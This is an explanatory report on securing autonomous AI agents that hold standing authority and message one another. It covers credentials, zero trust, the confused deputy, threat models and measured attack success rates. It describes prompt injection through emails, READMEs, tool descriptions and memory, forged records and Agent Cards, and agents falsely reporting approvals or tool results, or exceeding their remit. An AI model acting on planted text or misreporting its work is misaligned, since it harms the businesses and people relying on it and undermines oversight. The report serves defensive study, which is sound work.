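# Security models for autonomous AI agents that hold standing authority and exchange messages

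## What keys and network perimeters assume about the user

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a database connection, a web browser or a company's messaging system. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* (published by the network company Cloudflare in August 2026) gives the example of a finance team's agent that each night collects a report of settled payments, compares it with two of the company's ledgers and posts a short summary for the team. The methods for restricting such an agent come mostly from older computer security, which was developed for people at keyboards and programs that do the same thing every time.

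A principal is the person, organisation or program on whose authority an action takes place. In the example, the principal is the finance team. The agent needs permission to read the ledgers. If it keeps that permission from one night to the next, as a long-lived key or a permanent role, it has standing authority. Task-bound authority ends with the task it was issued for. Standing authority is more convenient, but the permission stays in force even when the agent has no work to do.

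Two common standards are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which carries messages and tasks between agents. Both bring the agent text that its principal did not write. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model treats text in the material it reads as instructions. The model can make this mistake because it receives both its principal's orders and the material it is working on as text. If a supplier's payment report contains a sentence addressed to the agent, the model may act on it as though the finance team had written it.

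Authentication means establishing who is making a request, and authorisation means deciding whether they may do what they ask. A bank clerk authenticates a customer by checking their passport, then authorises a withdrawal by checking whether that customer may draw on the account. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), frames the two as questions about every request: how much confidence there is in the requester's identity, and whether access is allowable at that level of confidence.

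### How a server checks a request

The simplest credential in wide use is the API key. (An API, or application programming interface, is the part of a service that other programs call.) The service generates a long random string and gives it to a customer. The customer stores the string where a program can find it, and the program attaches it to each request. The server looks up the string in a table to find the customer's account, then does what the request asks. This proves only that the sender had a copy of the string. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post on identity for AI agents, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that API keys do not prove identity and usually give access to a whole service rather than part of it. People also leave keys exposed in configuration files and logs.

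A login session starts when a person enters a password and often a second factor, such as a code from a phone or a touch on a hardware key. Once the server has checked these, it generates a random session secret and sends it to the user's browser, which normally stores it in a cookie and returns it with every later request. The server matches the secret to the login, so the user doesn't have to enter the password again. NIST's *Session Management*, a chapter of its 2025 digital identity guidelines, requires a secret of at least 64 bits, which allows at least 18 quintillion possible values. The secret stops working when the user logs out, after a fixed period, or after a period of inactivity.

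The server can tell that the browser holds a secret issued after a successful login, but not that the same person is still at the computer. NIST wants people to log in again periodically because a user may have walked away without logging out. It still prefers sessions to constant password requests, because people who must keep typing passwords find ways around them.

OAuth deals with a different problem, that of letting one service act for a user at another. Users once did this by handing over their passwords. As Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, explains, the second service then had to store the password, could reach far more of the account than it needed, and kept its access until the user changed the password, which cut off every other service too. Hardt's example is a user who wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. With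 OAuth it goes like this:

1. The printing service asks for her permission, preferably by sending her browser to an authorisation server that the photo site trusts.
2. She logs in there and approves the request. The printing service receives a grant, which is a credential recording her approval, and never sees her password.
3. The printing service authenticates itself to the authorisation server and exchanges the grant for an access token. The token is a string that stands for a particular set of permissions (its "scope") and a lifetime.
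4. The printing service presents the token to the photo site along with its request for the photos.
5. The photo site validates the token and, if it is good, sends the photos.

A common form of access token is the bearer token, a digital pass that works for whoever presents it. Jones and Hardt (2012), who wrote the companion standard on these tokens, define them by the fact that the bearer need not prove possession of any cryptographic key. The photo site rejects a token that has expired, that someone has revoked or altered, or whose scope is too narrow for the request. In the standard's sample response the token lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour, and comes with a refresh token, which the client can trade for a new access token when the old one runs out. (A revision, Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, was still a draft in September 2026.)

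A valid bearer token proves that an authorisation server approved this access at some earlier time. It does not prove that the sender is the printing service, since a stolen copy works equally well, or that the user is near a computer. NIST forbids services to treat a token alone as a sign of her presence, because the token may remain valid long after she has left the application. OAuth was in this respect an early step away from relying on a person at the keyboard, because the user decides once and software then acts for her while she does something else.

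Mutual TLS gives the server better evidence about the machine. TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. Ordinarily, only the website identifies itself. In mutual TLS, the client also identifies itself, using a certificate, which is a signed statement that links a name to a public key. The matching private key stays on the client's machine. When the two connect, the server presents its own certificate, proves that it holds the matching private key, and asks for the client's certificate. The client sends its certificate and uses its private key to sign a record of the exchange so far. The server checks the signature against the client's public key, and checks that the certificate has not expired and was signed by an issuer the server accepts.

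The private key never crosses the network, so an eavesdropper who records the whole exchange has nothing to reuse. (Later designs bind access tokens to a key for the same reason.) The exchange gives the server good evidence that the machine or program at the other end holds a particular key, but no evidence about who is using that machine or for what purpose.

### From the castle wall to zero trust

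For a long time most companies relied on where a request came from instead of asking for this much proof every time. A firewall, which passes or blocks traffic according to rules, stood between the company's internal network and the internet. Staff in the office were inside the firewall, and staff elsewhere connected through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel that gave them much the same access. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014), the paper in which Google described its move away from this arrangement, compares it to a medieval castle with thick walls, a moat and one guarded gate.

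An attacker who gets past the perimeter and takes over one laptop can then move to other machines on the internal network. Rose and colleagues call this lateral movement one of the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. Meanwhile, a growing share of what the perimeter was supposed to protect had moved outside it, as employees worked from phones and from home, and companies rented software and storage in other firms' data centres.

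Security specialists had anticipated this problem. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, was arguing against trust based on network location, and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester. Zero trust means designing a system as though an attacker were already on the network. A request isn't trusted just because it comes from inside the network, and permission for one resource does not carry over to another. Rose and colleagues explain the aim with an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone in the departure area beyond it is trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each gate, which shrinks the area where people are trusted without further checks.

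Google's version, BeyondCorp, bases access on the user and the device, regardless of the network. Only managed devices, which the company buys and tracks in an inventory, can open company applications. Each has its own certificate, much as a client does in mutual TLS. Ward and Beyer note that the certificate grants no access by itself and instead serves as a key for looking up the company's information about the device. A second set of databases, tied to the personnel system, records each employee's job and groups. All requests pass through an access proxy, a server in front of the applications, and a component called the Access Control Engine decides whether to allow each one. The decision also depends on an inferred level of trust, which can fall if a laptop has missed a recent security update or the user connects from a new location.

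The rules can be fairly fine-grained. Google could limit a finance application to employees in the finance operations group using managed non-engineering devices, and set a stricter rule for updating a bug tracker entry than for viewing one.

### One employee's day

Suppose a human resources clerk works for a company with a system of this kind. When the clerk opens a company laptop at the office, the laptop presents its certificate to the network and gets a connection that allows little more than internet access. If the certificate has expired, the laptop joins a separate network with very limited access instead. At a coffee shop, the clerk skips this step and joins the local Wi-Fi without a VPN. Everything after that is the same in both places.

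When the clerk opens the personnel application, the request goes to the access proxy and the laptop presents its certificate again. The proxy finds no login for the clerk and redirects the browser to a central login page, where the clerk enters a password and a second factor and receives a short-lived token. The proxy now has a certificate that identifies the laptop and a token that identifies the clerk. The engine checks that the clerk belongs to the right group, that the laptop is a managed device in good standing, and that the clerk and the laptop each have a high enough trust level. If any check fails, the engine refuses the request.

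Ward and Beyer describe these steps for a Google engineer opening a code-review tool. The engine repeats its checks on every request, which for the clerk means a few dozen times by the end of the day. Rose and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who normally handles 20 to 30 employee records a day.

One afternoon the count passes 100. Each request is allowable, since opening personnel records is the clerk's job. A system that judges every request in isolation would let them all through, so Rose and colleagues prefer one that keeps a history for each user and can send an alert when behaviour departs from it. The figures in their example are invented, and a thief who opened only 30 records a day would not trigger this alert. When an alert does arrive, security staff can make the clerk log in again, which will stop an intruder who has stolen the session but not the second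 factor. They can also end the session, or telephone the clerk to ask whether there is a legitimate reason for the requests, such as an audit.

A security team can question a human user before restoring access. In *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), Google's proposed successor to BeyondCorp, only the security team can lift some suspensions of access, and it may interview the user and the user's manager first.

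### Who decides what the credential does

These controls suit the clerk very well. Silverlock describes BeyondCorp's intended user as a person who logs in at the start of the day, owns one or two machines and works at a human pace, so the system has only "a trickle of access decisions" to make. Each of these traits supports some part of the controls.

Keys and network perimeters assume that the user works at human speed. At one record a minute, the clerk needs an hour and forty minutes to open a hundred records. If an alert takes ten minutes to reach someone and another ten to prompt a telephone call, the clerk has opened only about twenty records by the time of the call. A program that opens ten records a second opens all hundred in ten seconds, so the call serves mainly to find out what was lost.

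Recognizing a user by device also relies on each employee having few devices. A company can buy, certify and keep track of one or two laptops per employee, so a request in an employee's name from an unknown machine stands out. If every employee used several hundred short-lived machines a day, an unfamiliar one would give little reason for suspicion.

People's work is also regular, and Google's migration depended on this. Ward and Beyer report that the company first ran a simulator of the new network's rules on users' machines and looked for devices on which more than 99.9% of traffic would have been permitted over 30 consecutive days. For devices above 99.99%, it switched the simulator to blocking, and after another 30 successful days it treated them as ready to move. It also chose users partly by job, since people in finance or sales use a known set of applications. This plan works for users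 whose next month will look much like their last, and the same regularity makes 100 records in a day look odd.

Finally, the clerk knows who the employer is, has some reason for opening each file, and can lose the job if that reason is bad. This accountability is why NIST objects to credentials shared between people, or between people and agents. Once two parties use the same login, nobody can establish afterwards which of them acted.

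Credential-based security assumes that whoever holds a credential also decides what is done with it, though its designers seldom had reason to say so. An API key, session cookie, access token or certificate gives the server some evidence about the holder, and the server then treats the request as expressing the wishes of the holder or of a user who approved it. Most of the effort in the field has therefore gone into keeping credentials with their rightful holders. Short lifetimes, second factors and keys that never leave the machine are good defences against theft, but they do nothing when the rightful holder is acting on someone else's instructions, as an agent does when it obeys text planted in something it reads.

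The assumption was never entirely true of people. A fraudulent email can persuade an honest clerk to send a file to a stranger, and the server will record a valid login from an uncompromised laptop. Companies have tolerated this risk because it is limited. The fraudster has to persuade an employee who may well find the request strange, and who works at human speed and can describe the email afterwards. Training and checking requests by telephone can partly control a risk of that size.

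Programs put more strain on this assumption, and did so well before language models. A service account belongs to a piece of software, such as a payroll system or an overnight batch job. OAuth has a grant type for this case, in which the client obtains a token with its own credentials and acts, in Hardt's words, "on its own behalf", with no user to approve anything. As Silverlock notes, service accounts often have broad permissions and long-lived keys that their owners rarely replace. They have no second factor, since there is nobody to touch a hardware key, and there is nobody to telephone.

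Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that software that helps run a company's security may log in with only an API key where a human administrator would need a second factor. They also warned that an attacker able to interact with this software might trick it into doing something the attacker had no right to do. They described how such software should authenticate itself as an open issue, and it remains one for AI agents. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), issued for public comment in February, includes questions about what would count as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.

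Service accounts were tolerable because they ran fixed code. A payroll program reads the same tables every month and pays the people it finds there. If an employee's address field contains an odd sentence, the program prints it on an envelope like any other address. The program can have bugs, and attackers do exploit them, but engineers can read the code beforehand to see what it will do, and when they fix a fault it stays fixed until somebody changes the code again. The people who wrote and approved the program made its decisions in advance, so the old assumption still held indirectly, even though the software held the credential. An AI agent can hold the same kind of account, with the same key and permissions, but it works out its next step while it runs, partly from whatever it has just read.

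## Drawing up the threat model for agents that read one another's messages

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong in a system, who or what could cause it, and how. Planted text can steer an AI agent, so the agent's threat model has to cover what it reads as well as the keys it holds.

The work starts with an inventory. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, describe each agent by its role, the tools it may use and the other agents that may send it messages. It helps to add whose text the agent reads, since that is where planted instructions get in. Suppose an online shop runs three agents:

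| Agent | What it can do without asking | Whose text it reads | Which agents can message it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking agent | Look up parcels, add notes to orders | Couriers, support agent | Support agent |
| Support agent (A) | Read orders, answer customers, request refunds | Customers, tracking agent | Tracking agent |
| Payments agent (B) | Refund up to $200 per order | Support agent, notes on orders | Support agent |

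The second column records what each agent's keys and role allow. The shop also requires a manager to approve every refund, but that rule exists only in B's instructions. B can still issue a refund without approval, so the table leaves the rule out.

The next step is to trace how text can travel between agents. The tracking agent cannot message B, but it writes notes on orders and B reads those notes. Text from a courier can therefore reach the agent that holds the payment key, either through the notes or through A. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a shared file system. The companies they consulted rarely connected agents across business functions on purpose, but agents working for different employees could still interact through shared documents, calendars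 and code, so a company may have links it never planned. A filter on incoming email won't cover these links, because messages between agents never pass through it, as Paul and Nandy point out.

The last part of the threat model is a description of what the attacker can do. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), the attacker can write content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, but cannot change the agent's software, tools or policy. The paper treats the language model as an untrusted part of the system. It assumes that planted text will sometimes manipulate the model, and studies whether the surrounding software then carries out the resulting action. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) tests its design against progressively stronger attackers, up to one who holds the secret used to sign the agents' permissions.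 Testing against stronger attackers is useful because an attack may fail only because the attacker lacks a credential that could later leak.

### The confused deputy

B is in the position of a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate authority and uses it for someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy introduced the idea in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a "nearly true story" set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

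Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave the compiler permission to write files there. A customer could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

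Hardy found no good way to fix this inside the compiler. The compiler could block output to its own directory, but some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could block the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too. The code had been correct until the company gave the compiler the extra permission.

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters". The company gave it authority to write the statistics and the customer gave it authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, unforgeable references that identify a file and permit the program to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give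 it one for the billing file unless the customer already had one.

Language models are prone to the same confusion, and it is harder to fix in them. The compiler received the customer's file name in a known place, so a programmer could work out which authority should apply to it. A model receives its owner's instructions, a customer's email and another agent's message in the same stream of text. Developers can label the parts, but the labels are also text and can be imitated. Paul and Nandy include messages that imitate system formatting among their 14 attack routes. Reid and colleagues add that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a prompt.

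According to *Silent Egress* (2026), Hardy's compiler was confused about which principal it was serving, whereas an agent that reads a planted instruction is confused about what its principal intended. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an order to send data elsewhere, the agent may follow the order as though it were part of the user's request.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy problem using a set *R* of permitted (party, resource) pairs. The problem occurs when (user, resource) is not in *R* but (agent, resource) is. In the paper's example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, supplies it. The agent should have used the employee's permissions instead of its own.

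This remedy would not protect the finance team's ledger agent. The finance team may read the ledgers, so the pair is in *R*, and a planted instruction to read them and copy them elsewhere does not meet the definition. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) covers this case with a broader description: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." This describes the danger better but is harder to enforce, because a server has no table of intended uses to check, as it does for permissions.

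### A $120 refund on order 81

Suppose A, the shop's support agent, asks B to refund $120 on order 81 and says a manager approved it. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) uses a similar refund to introduce a method for attaching evidence to such claims.

The firewall lets A's server connect to B's because the shop set up the two agents to work together. Mutual TLS establishes that the sender holds A's private key and that nobody altered the message on the way. B's role check confirms that A may request refunds and that B may issue them up to $200. B then uses its payment key to send the refund to the payment company, which matches the key to the shop's account.

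| Check | What it establishes | Manager approved | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | A's server may connect to B's | Pass | Pass |
| Mutual TLS | The message came, unaltered, from a holder of A's key | Pass | Pass |
| B's role check | A may request refunds, and B may issue this amount | Pass | Pass |
| B's payment key | The refund comes from the shop's account | Pass | Pass |

None of these checks takes the manager's decision as an input, so they return the same results whether or not the manager made one. Adding another check on the sender would not help. A signed Agent Card (the file in which an A2A agent publishes its address, skills and login requirements) or a signature on the message would establish only where the message came from. As Ghosh points out, a lying agent can sign a false message with its own key.

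B's software could reduce the risk with ordinary business checks, confirming that order 81 exists, that the customer paid at least $120 and that the shop has not already refunded it. These checks would stop a refund on an invented order, but not an unapproved refund on a real one. Asking A to confirm the approval would help little, because A may answer from the same text that misled it. To verify the approval, B needs evidence that A could not have written.

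The manager's decision determines whether a refund is proper, but the formal definition of the confused deputy doesn't take that decision into account. If A counts as the user, B would be a confused deputy on every refund that A requests, because B has access to the payment account and A doesn't. That would include refunds a manager really approved, even though the shop created B to issue refunds at A's request.

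### How agent traffic differs from human traffic

A payments clerk might also take a colleague's word for an approval. Several features of agents make this more dangerous.

Credentials and agents can both remain active after their work is done. An agent's task may take minutes, but a long-lived key still works afterwards, and Silverlock warns that an intruder can reuse a leftover copy. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running after the agent that started them has stopped.

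**Agents work at machine speed.** B's $200 limit applies to each order, so B could refund $120 on a different order every second, losing the shop $7,200 a minute, without exceeding the limit. Copies make this worse because a company can start many agents from one specification, and Reid and colleagues note that they will all have the same flaw, which has no real parallel among employees who think independently.

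**Memory carries text from one task to the next.** The slides *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) give the example of an attacker planting text in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, where it affects Gemini's behaviour weeks later. A filter that inspects only the current day's email would miss it. An agent's own notes therefore belong in the inventory's column for text that other people may have written.

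**Authority combines across hops.** Neither the courier nor the tracking agent can issue a refund, but the path through the three agents connects the courier's text to B's payment key. Silverlock warns that the record of whom the work is for and what that person may do can disappear somewhere along such a chain. An agent can also pass on the key itself. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a coding assistant leaks its powerful access token when it hands a task to a less privileged agent. An attacker can then make a private code repository public by sending a request to the second agent.

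**The sender may be misled.** Ghosh notes that language models sometimes report the results of tool calls that never happened, so A's report is weak evidence even when nobody has attacked A. If B accepts a false claim from A, it may record the refund as approved. Another agent that reads the record will then find what looks like a second source for the claim.

### Four sources of harm

A false approval for order 81 could arise in four ways, and a control that addresses one may not address the others.

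An outside attacker might plant text in a customer email that leads A to report an approval. This attacker can write to A but does not hold its keys. Filters on incoming text can help, and so can limits on what A may request after reading a stranger's email. An attacker who steals a bearer token is also an outsider, but the usual defences against token theft apply.

A compromised agent is more dangerous because the attacker can use its credentials. Ghosh assumes an adversary who fully controls the sender and can compose any message, replay old ones and have the result signed in the usual way. The loss then depends mostly on how much authority the agent had. *Delegation Without Trust* lists sub-agents with broader permissions than their tasks require as a separate threat, because an attacker who takes one over can do more damage. Ghosh also counts a model under prompt injection as fully controlled,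 so the line between an outside attacker and a compromised agent is not sharp. It is still useful to ask whether a proposed control would work against someone who can use the compromised agent's key.

Agents can also mislead one another by mistake, without an attacker. A might read an approval for order 18 and report it as an approval for order 81. A filter for planted instructions would pass the message, and A's signature would be genuine. In a hypothetical case from Sotiropoulos, a monitoring agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack and other agents shut down services in response. Reid and colleagues describe a real case in which four agents spent four days looking for a contact list that one of them had invented, partly because another had created an empty file with the list's name.

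An agent may also exceed its remit while pursuing a legitimate goal. If the shop tells A to resolve complaints quickly, A might report an approval because refunds resolve complaints. Reid and colleagues attribute such failures to a gap between what the principal meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it while working. They note that an agent may solve a problem in a way no employee would consider, particularly when the instruction is incomplete. Login checks and injection filters would detect nothing, because A's identity is genuine and nobody has tampered with its inputs. A limit outside the model can still stop the refund, whatever A's reason for requesting it.

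### Two published lists of threats

Few companies need to think of every threat from scratch. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, released one for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced these ten entries:

1. Agent goal hijack: planted text turns the agent towards someone else's goal.
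2. Tool misuse: the agent uses tools it has permission to use, but in harmful ways.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: the agent borrows or inherits more authority than it should have.
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: outside tools, models or agents introduce harmful behaviour.
5. Unexpected code execution: the agent writes or runs unsafe code.
6. Memory and context poisoning: false information in stored text affects later work.
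7. Insecure inter-agent communication: someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents.
8. Cascading failures: one fault spreads through connected agents.
9. Human-agent trust exploitation: people approve harmful actions because they trust the agent's account.
10. Rogue agents: an agent departs from its purpose and acts independently.

The entries overlap. The refund could be classed as a goal hijack if an email misled A, insecure communication if someone forged A's message, or a cascading failure if A passed on a mistake. B's part might come under identity and privilege abuse, where Sotiropoulos places the confused deputy. The list is useful as a checklist but a poor basis for counting risks, since one event could appear under several entries.

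The evidence behind the entries is also uneven. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that incidents shaped the list, but their announcement names a specific one for only six entries. Insecure inter-agent communication and cascading failures are among the four without one, and Sotiropoulos's slides illustrate both with hypothetical cases. At the end of 2025, then, the list had less to show for threats between agents than for attacks on a single agent. (OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) had already applied its longer catalogue of agent threats to systems with several agents.)

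In their August 2026 framework, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Reid and colleagues instead sort deployments by who governs the agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all of them. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, as in an online marketplace. In an open environment, no common rules bind the agents, and an organisation may not know who runs the agent it is dealing with.

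This approach is more useful for deciding who can fix a problem. If the shop runs both A and B, it can require B's software to check authority again before each refund. If A belongs to a seller on a marketplace, the shop cannot inspect A, and the two companies may mean different things by "approved". The companies need shared definitions and a way to settle disputes, because the shop can't simply take back money it has paid to another company. If A is a customer's personal agent, the shop has no reason to believe anything it says about a manager.

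Reid and colleagues warn that organisations can put themselves in the wrong tier. For example, a shop may think of its customer service system as entirely its own when some of the messages it receives come from customers' agents.

The framework also covers harms that OWASP's ten entries don't name. Pricing agents might settle on high prices without exchanging a message, or thousands of shopping agents might switch suppliers at the same moment and destabilise a market. Neither harm requires a compromised agent. The framework deliberately leaves out failures that involve only one agent, and refers readers to guides including OWASP's list for those. A company with several agents will probably want to use both, starting with the tiers to work out which agents it can control and then going through OWASP's entries for each of them.

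### The case that this is old identity management

Some practitioners think the field overstates its novelty. Hale (2026) argues in *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition* that companies can reframe what they already know and give agents their own identities, controls and accountability. On this view, an agent is another account to manage, although it acts very quickly.

The view that agents mostly raise familiar security problems has considerable support. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file decades before language-model agents existed, and the coding assistant's leaked token is a familiar mistake with credentials. Silverlock, who proposes a new access model, concedes that least privilege (giving each user only the authority a task requires) is as old as access control, and that the change is in how quickly and how often a system must enforce it. Reid and colleagues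 say that organisations can extend several existing practices to agents, including minimum permissions, audit trails and separation of duties (preventing one person from both initiating and approving an important action).

The refund example supports the sceptics more than it might seem to. When a colleague says a manager has agreed to a payment, a well-run accounts department checks for the manager's approval in a record that the colleague cannot edit before it pays. If the shop applied the same practice to B, most false approvals would fail, whichever of the four sources they came from.

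The sceptics' case is weaker if it means that managing identities and permissions is enough. Every check in the refund example worked, and B would still have paid. Employees catch some of what those controls miss, because they remember rules that aren't in the software and have reason to follow them. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and legal liability do not deter an agent. The shop's rule about managers may have been adequate when a clerk handled refunds. B's model receives it as one sentence among many, some of them written by strangers, so the shop needs to build the rule into the software that holds the payment key.

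## How often agents are misled by other agents

If the shop's payments agent acts on what the support agent tells it, the shop needs some idea of how often the support agent will be wrong. Lee and Tiwari showed in *Prompt Infection* (2024) that a planted instruction could copy itself from one agent to the next. Between September and November 2026, several teams published measurements of how often one agent misleads another, and their results range from 0% to almost 100%.

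Most of these figures are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts in which an agent does what the attacker intended. The teams defined attempts and successes differently, which explains much of the variation among the figures.

### Instructions hidden in messages

Paul and Nandy tried their 14 attack routes on a system of six agents that analysed financial filings. An orchestrator divided the work among agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output, and each agent had instructions to reject unauthorised requests. Paul and Nandy wrote 50 attack texts for each route and reworked the ones that failed in early rounds. An attack succeeded if the target agent acted outside its permitted scope.

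Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, more often than attacks through text typed by a user (19%) but less often than attacks through text returned by outside tools (43%). Cascades, in which the attacker manipulates the orchestrator so that one agent's failure spreads through the system, succeeded 28% of the time.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for a current system. Paul and Nandy ran each route on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024, and reported only the highest of the three results. The 31% figure is the average of four such maximums, so it may not describe any single model. The samples are also fairly small. The most successful message route worked 36% of the time across 50 texts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 50%.

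The 31% may also overstate how often an outsider would succeed, because Paul and Nandy describe several of the message attacks as coming from an agent that is already compromised. An outsider would first have to compromise that agent, then mislead another through it. In their tests, a poisoned document worked on the retrieval agent 48% of the time. If that agent's output then misled another agent 36% of the time, and the two steps were independent, the whole attack would work about 17% of the time.

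In October, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) reported some much lower rates in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*. They set up a group chat of three agents running a small Llama 3 model. A fourth participant relayed a human's messages, which the agents treated like messages from each other. One agent held a secret, and prompt injection mostly failed to extract it. The agent revealed the secret in one case, but the other two did not repeat it. Attempts to make the agents break simple rules, such as a ban on using numbers, succeeded between 0% and 40% of the time.

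The team then built a system on the A2A standard in which a root agent passed requests to sub-agents. All five attempts to obtain a secret key failed, but when the tester repeated the same request up to 15 times, three of five attempts succeeded. Attempts to read off-limits files succeeded between zero and five times out of five, depending on the file and the wording.

Each of these tests ran only three to five times, which is too few to show that the risk is low. An attack that works 45% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of failing five times in a row. A person also typed many of the attacks, so the tests mostly measure whether a system passes a bad request down to the agent that can carry it out, rather than whether one agent can deceive another.

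In an experiment with a larger sample from the same paper, Qiao and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini Pro choose agents for 106 flight-booking tasks by reading Agent Cards. When two cards offered the same service, the models chose the one with the more positive description about 98% of the time. Whoever runs an agent writes its card, so an agent can influence others before sending them a message.

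### The same text in different places

An agent's reaction also depends on where it finds a planted instruction. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the same text in different places. They built 30 long tasks in coding, office work and general tool use, with 36 places to put the text, including files, web pages, calendar entries and Slack messages. They tested agents running eight different models against 24 harmful goals, and generally counted only the runs in which the agent had read the planted text.

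An agent running GPT-5.4 followed the instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a project's README or to-do file as when it was in a code or data file. That is understandable, since a README usually tells people how to work on the project. Text at the end of a document also tended to work better than text at the start (51% against 40% for GPT-4o in the tool-use tasks). Tool descriptions, which an agent normally gets from the tool's supplier, were even more dangerous. Instructions placed there succeeded at least 67% of the time on six of the seven coding goals.

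The results depended heavily on the harmful action. With the text in the README, GPT-5.4 compiled a covert inventory of files in 86% of runs but never deleted a sensitive system file. Testing whether an agent will destroy something is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will leak information.

The choice of model mattered most of all. In the coding tasks, the same text succeeded 67% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12% against GPT-5.4, 0.6% against GPT-5.6 and never against Claude Opus 5. The weak spots moved around too. GPT-4o was most susceptible to web pages, local files and reviews, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to shared documents and calendar entries. A company that switches models will have to test again. (The near-zero rates are for one fixed text. When Guo and colleagues trained a model to write better ones, GPT-5.4 obeyed in a third of 30 test cases where standard texts had all failed.)

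Agents rarely said they had seen an attack. When GPT-4o read a text but did not carry out the attacker's goal, it ignored the text in 81% of cases and explicitly refused in fewer than 1%. GPT-5.4 refused in a third of such cases. An organization that counts refusals in its logs would therefore miss most failed attacks.

None of the 36 places was a direct message from another agent, but several were places where agents might leave text for one another, as the shop's tracking agent does with its notes on orders. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the payments agent's response to those notes could depend on where the shop's software displays them, which is easy to overlook when designing an order screen.

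### False reports that contain no instructions

The support agent's claim that a manager approved a refund contains nothing for an injection filter to find. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, November 2026) studies how such claims spread. It includes a simulated chain of three agents: an attacker, a worker, and an aggregator that gives the final answer.

Each trial used a short fictional passage and a two-choice question about it. The attacker misled the worker about the right answer, and the worker then wrote a report for the aggregator, which saw neither the attacker's messages nor the passage. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each served as the aggregator for 150 to 180 questions.

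| What the aggregator received | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Report from an honest worker | 0 of 780 |
| Report from a worker under attack | 751 of 780 |
| Report from a worker under attack, plus the passage | 0 of 780 |

The attacker fooled the worker 757 times, and the aggregator repeated the error in all but six of those cases. The aggregator had only the worker's report to go on, and a human manager with a false summary and no access to the file would probably have done the same. Still, the result shows that a strong model at the end of the chain can't make up for a misled one earlier on.

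The last row is more useful to a designer. Giving the aggregator the passage removed every error across 780 trials, even though the workers were as misled as before. The true error rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, and the attacker in this experiment could not alter the passage. The result supports the accounts department's habit of checking a manager's approval in a separate record before paying.

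Wang and Mannby also tested two widely used coding assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both can hand work to sub-agents that run cheaper models. The assistants had to answer questions from a store of files where the researchers had planted forged records among the genuine ones. Most of the forgeries carried two clues, a date earlier than that of the record they supposedly corrected and a missing catalogue line.

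| Product and type of forgery | Main model reads the files | Cheaper sub-agent reads them | Equally strong sub-agent reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, forged expert's note | 1 of 180 | 20 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 of 180 | 75 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Codex, forged expert's note | 0 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 1 of 180 |

The numbers measure wrong answers. Delegation did little harm when the sub-agent was as capable as the main model, so the main problem seems to be that a weaker model does the reading. This may be partly because summaries leave out warning signs. In the five-document test, Claude Code's main model noticed the missing catalogue information in all 180 runs when it opened the forgery itself, but the cheaper model's reports mentioned it in only 96.

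The paper's title slightly overstates the result. On the five-document forgery, the cheaper model working alone gave 136 wrong answers, and the combined system did much better than that. The main models were also unreliable against some forgeries. A forged correction notice misled Codex on 172 of 180 questions even when its main model read the files directly. When the researchers removed the two clues from that notice, Claude Code's main model failed on 175. Delegation therefore adds risk mainly where a careful reader would have caught the forgery.

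In one comparison, models accepted a false report 85% of the time when it came back as a sub-agent's result and 46% of the time when the same text came as a message from a peer. The 46% figure comes from only 39 trials.

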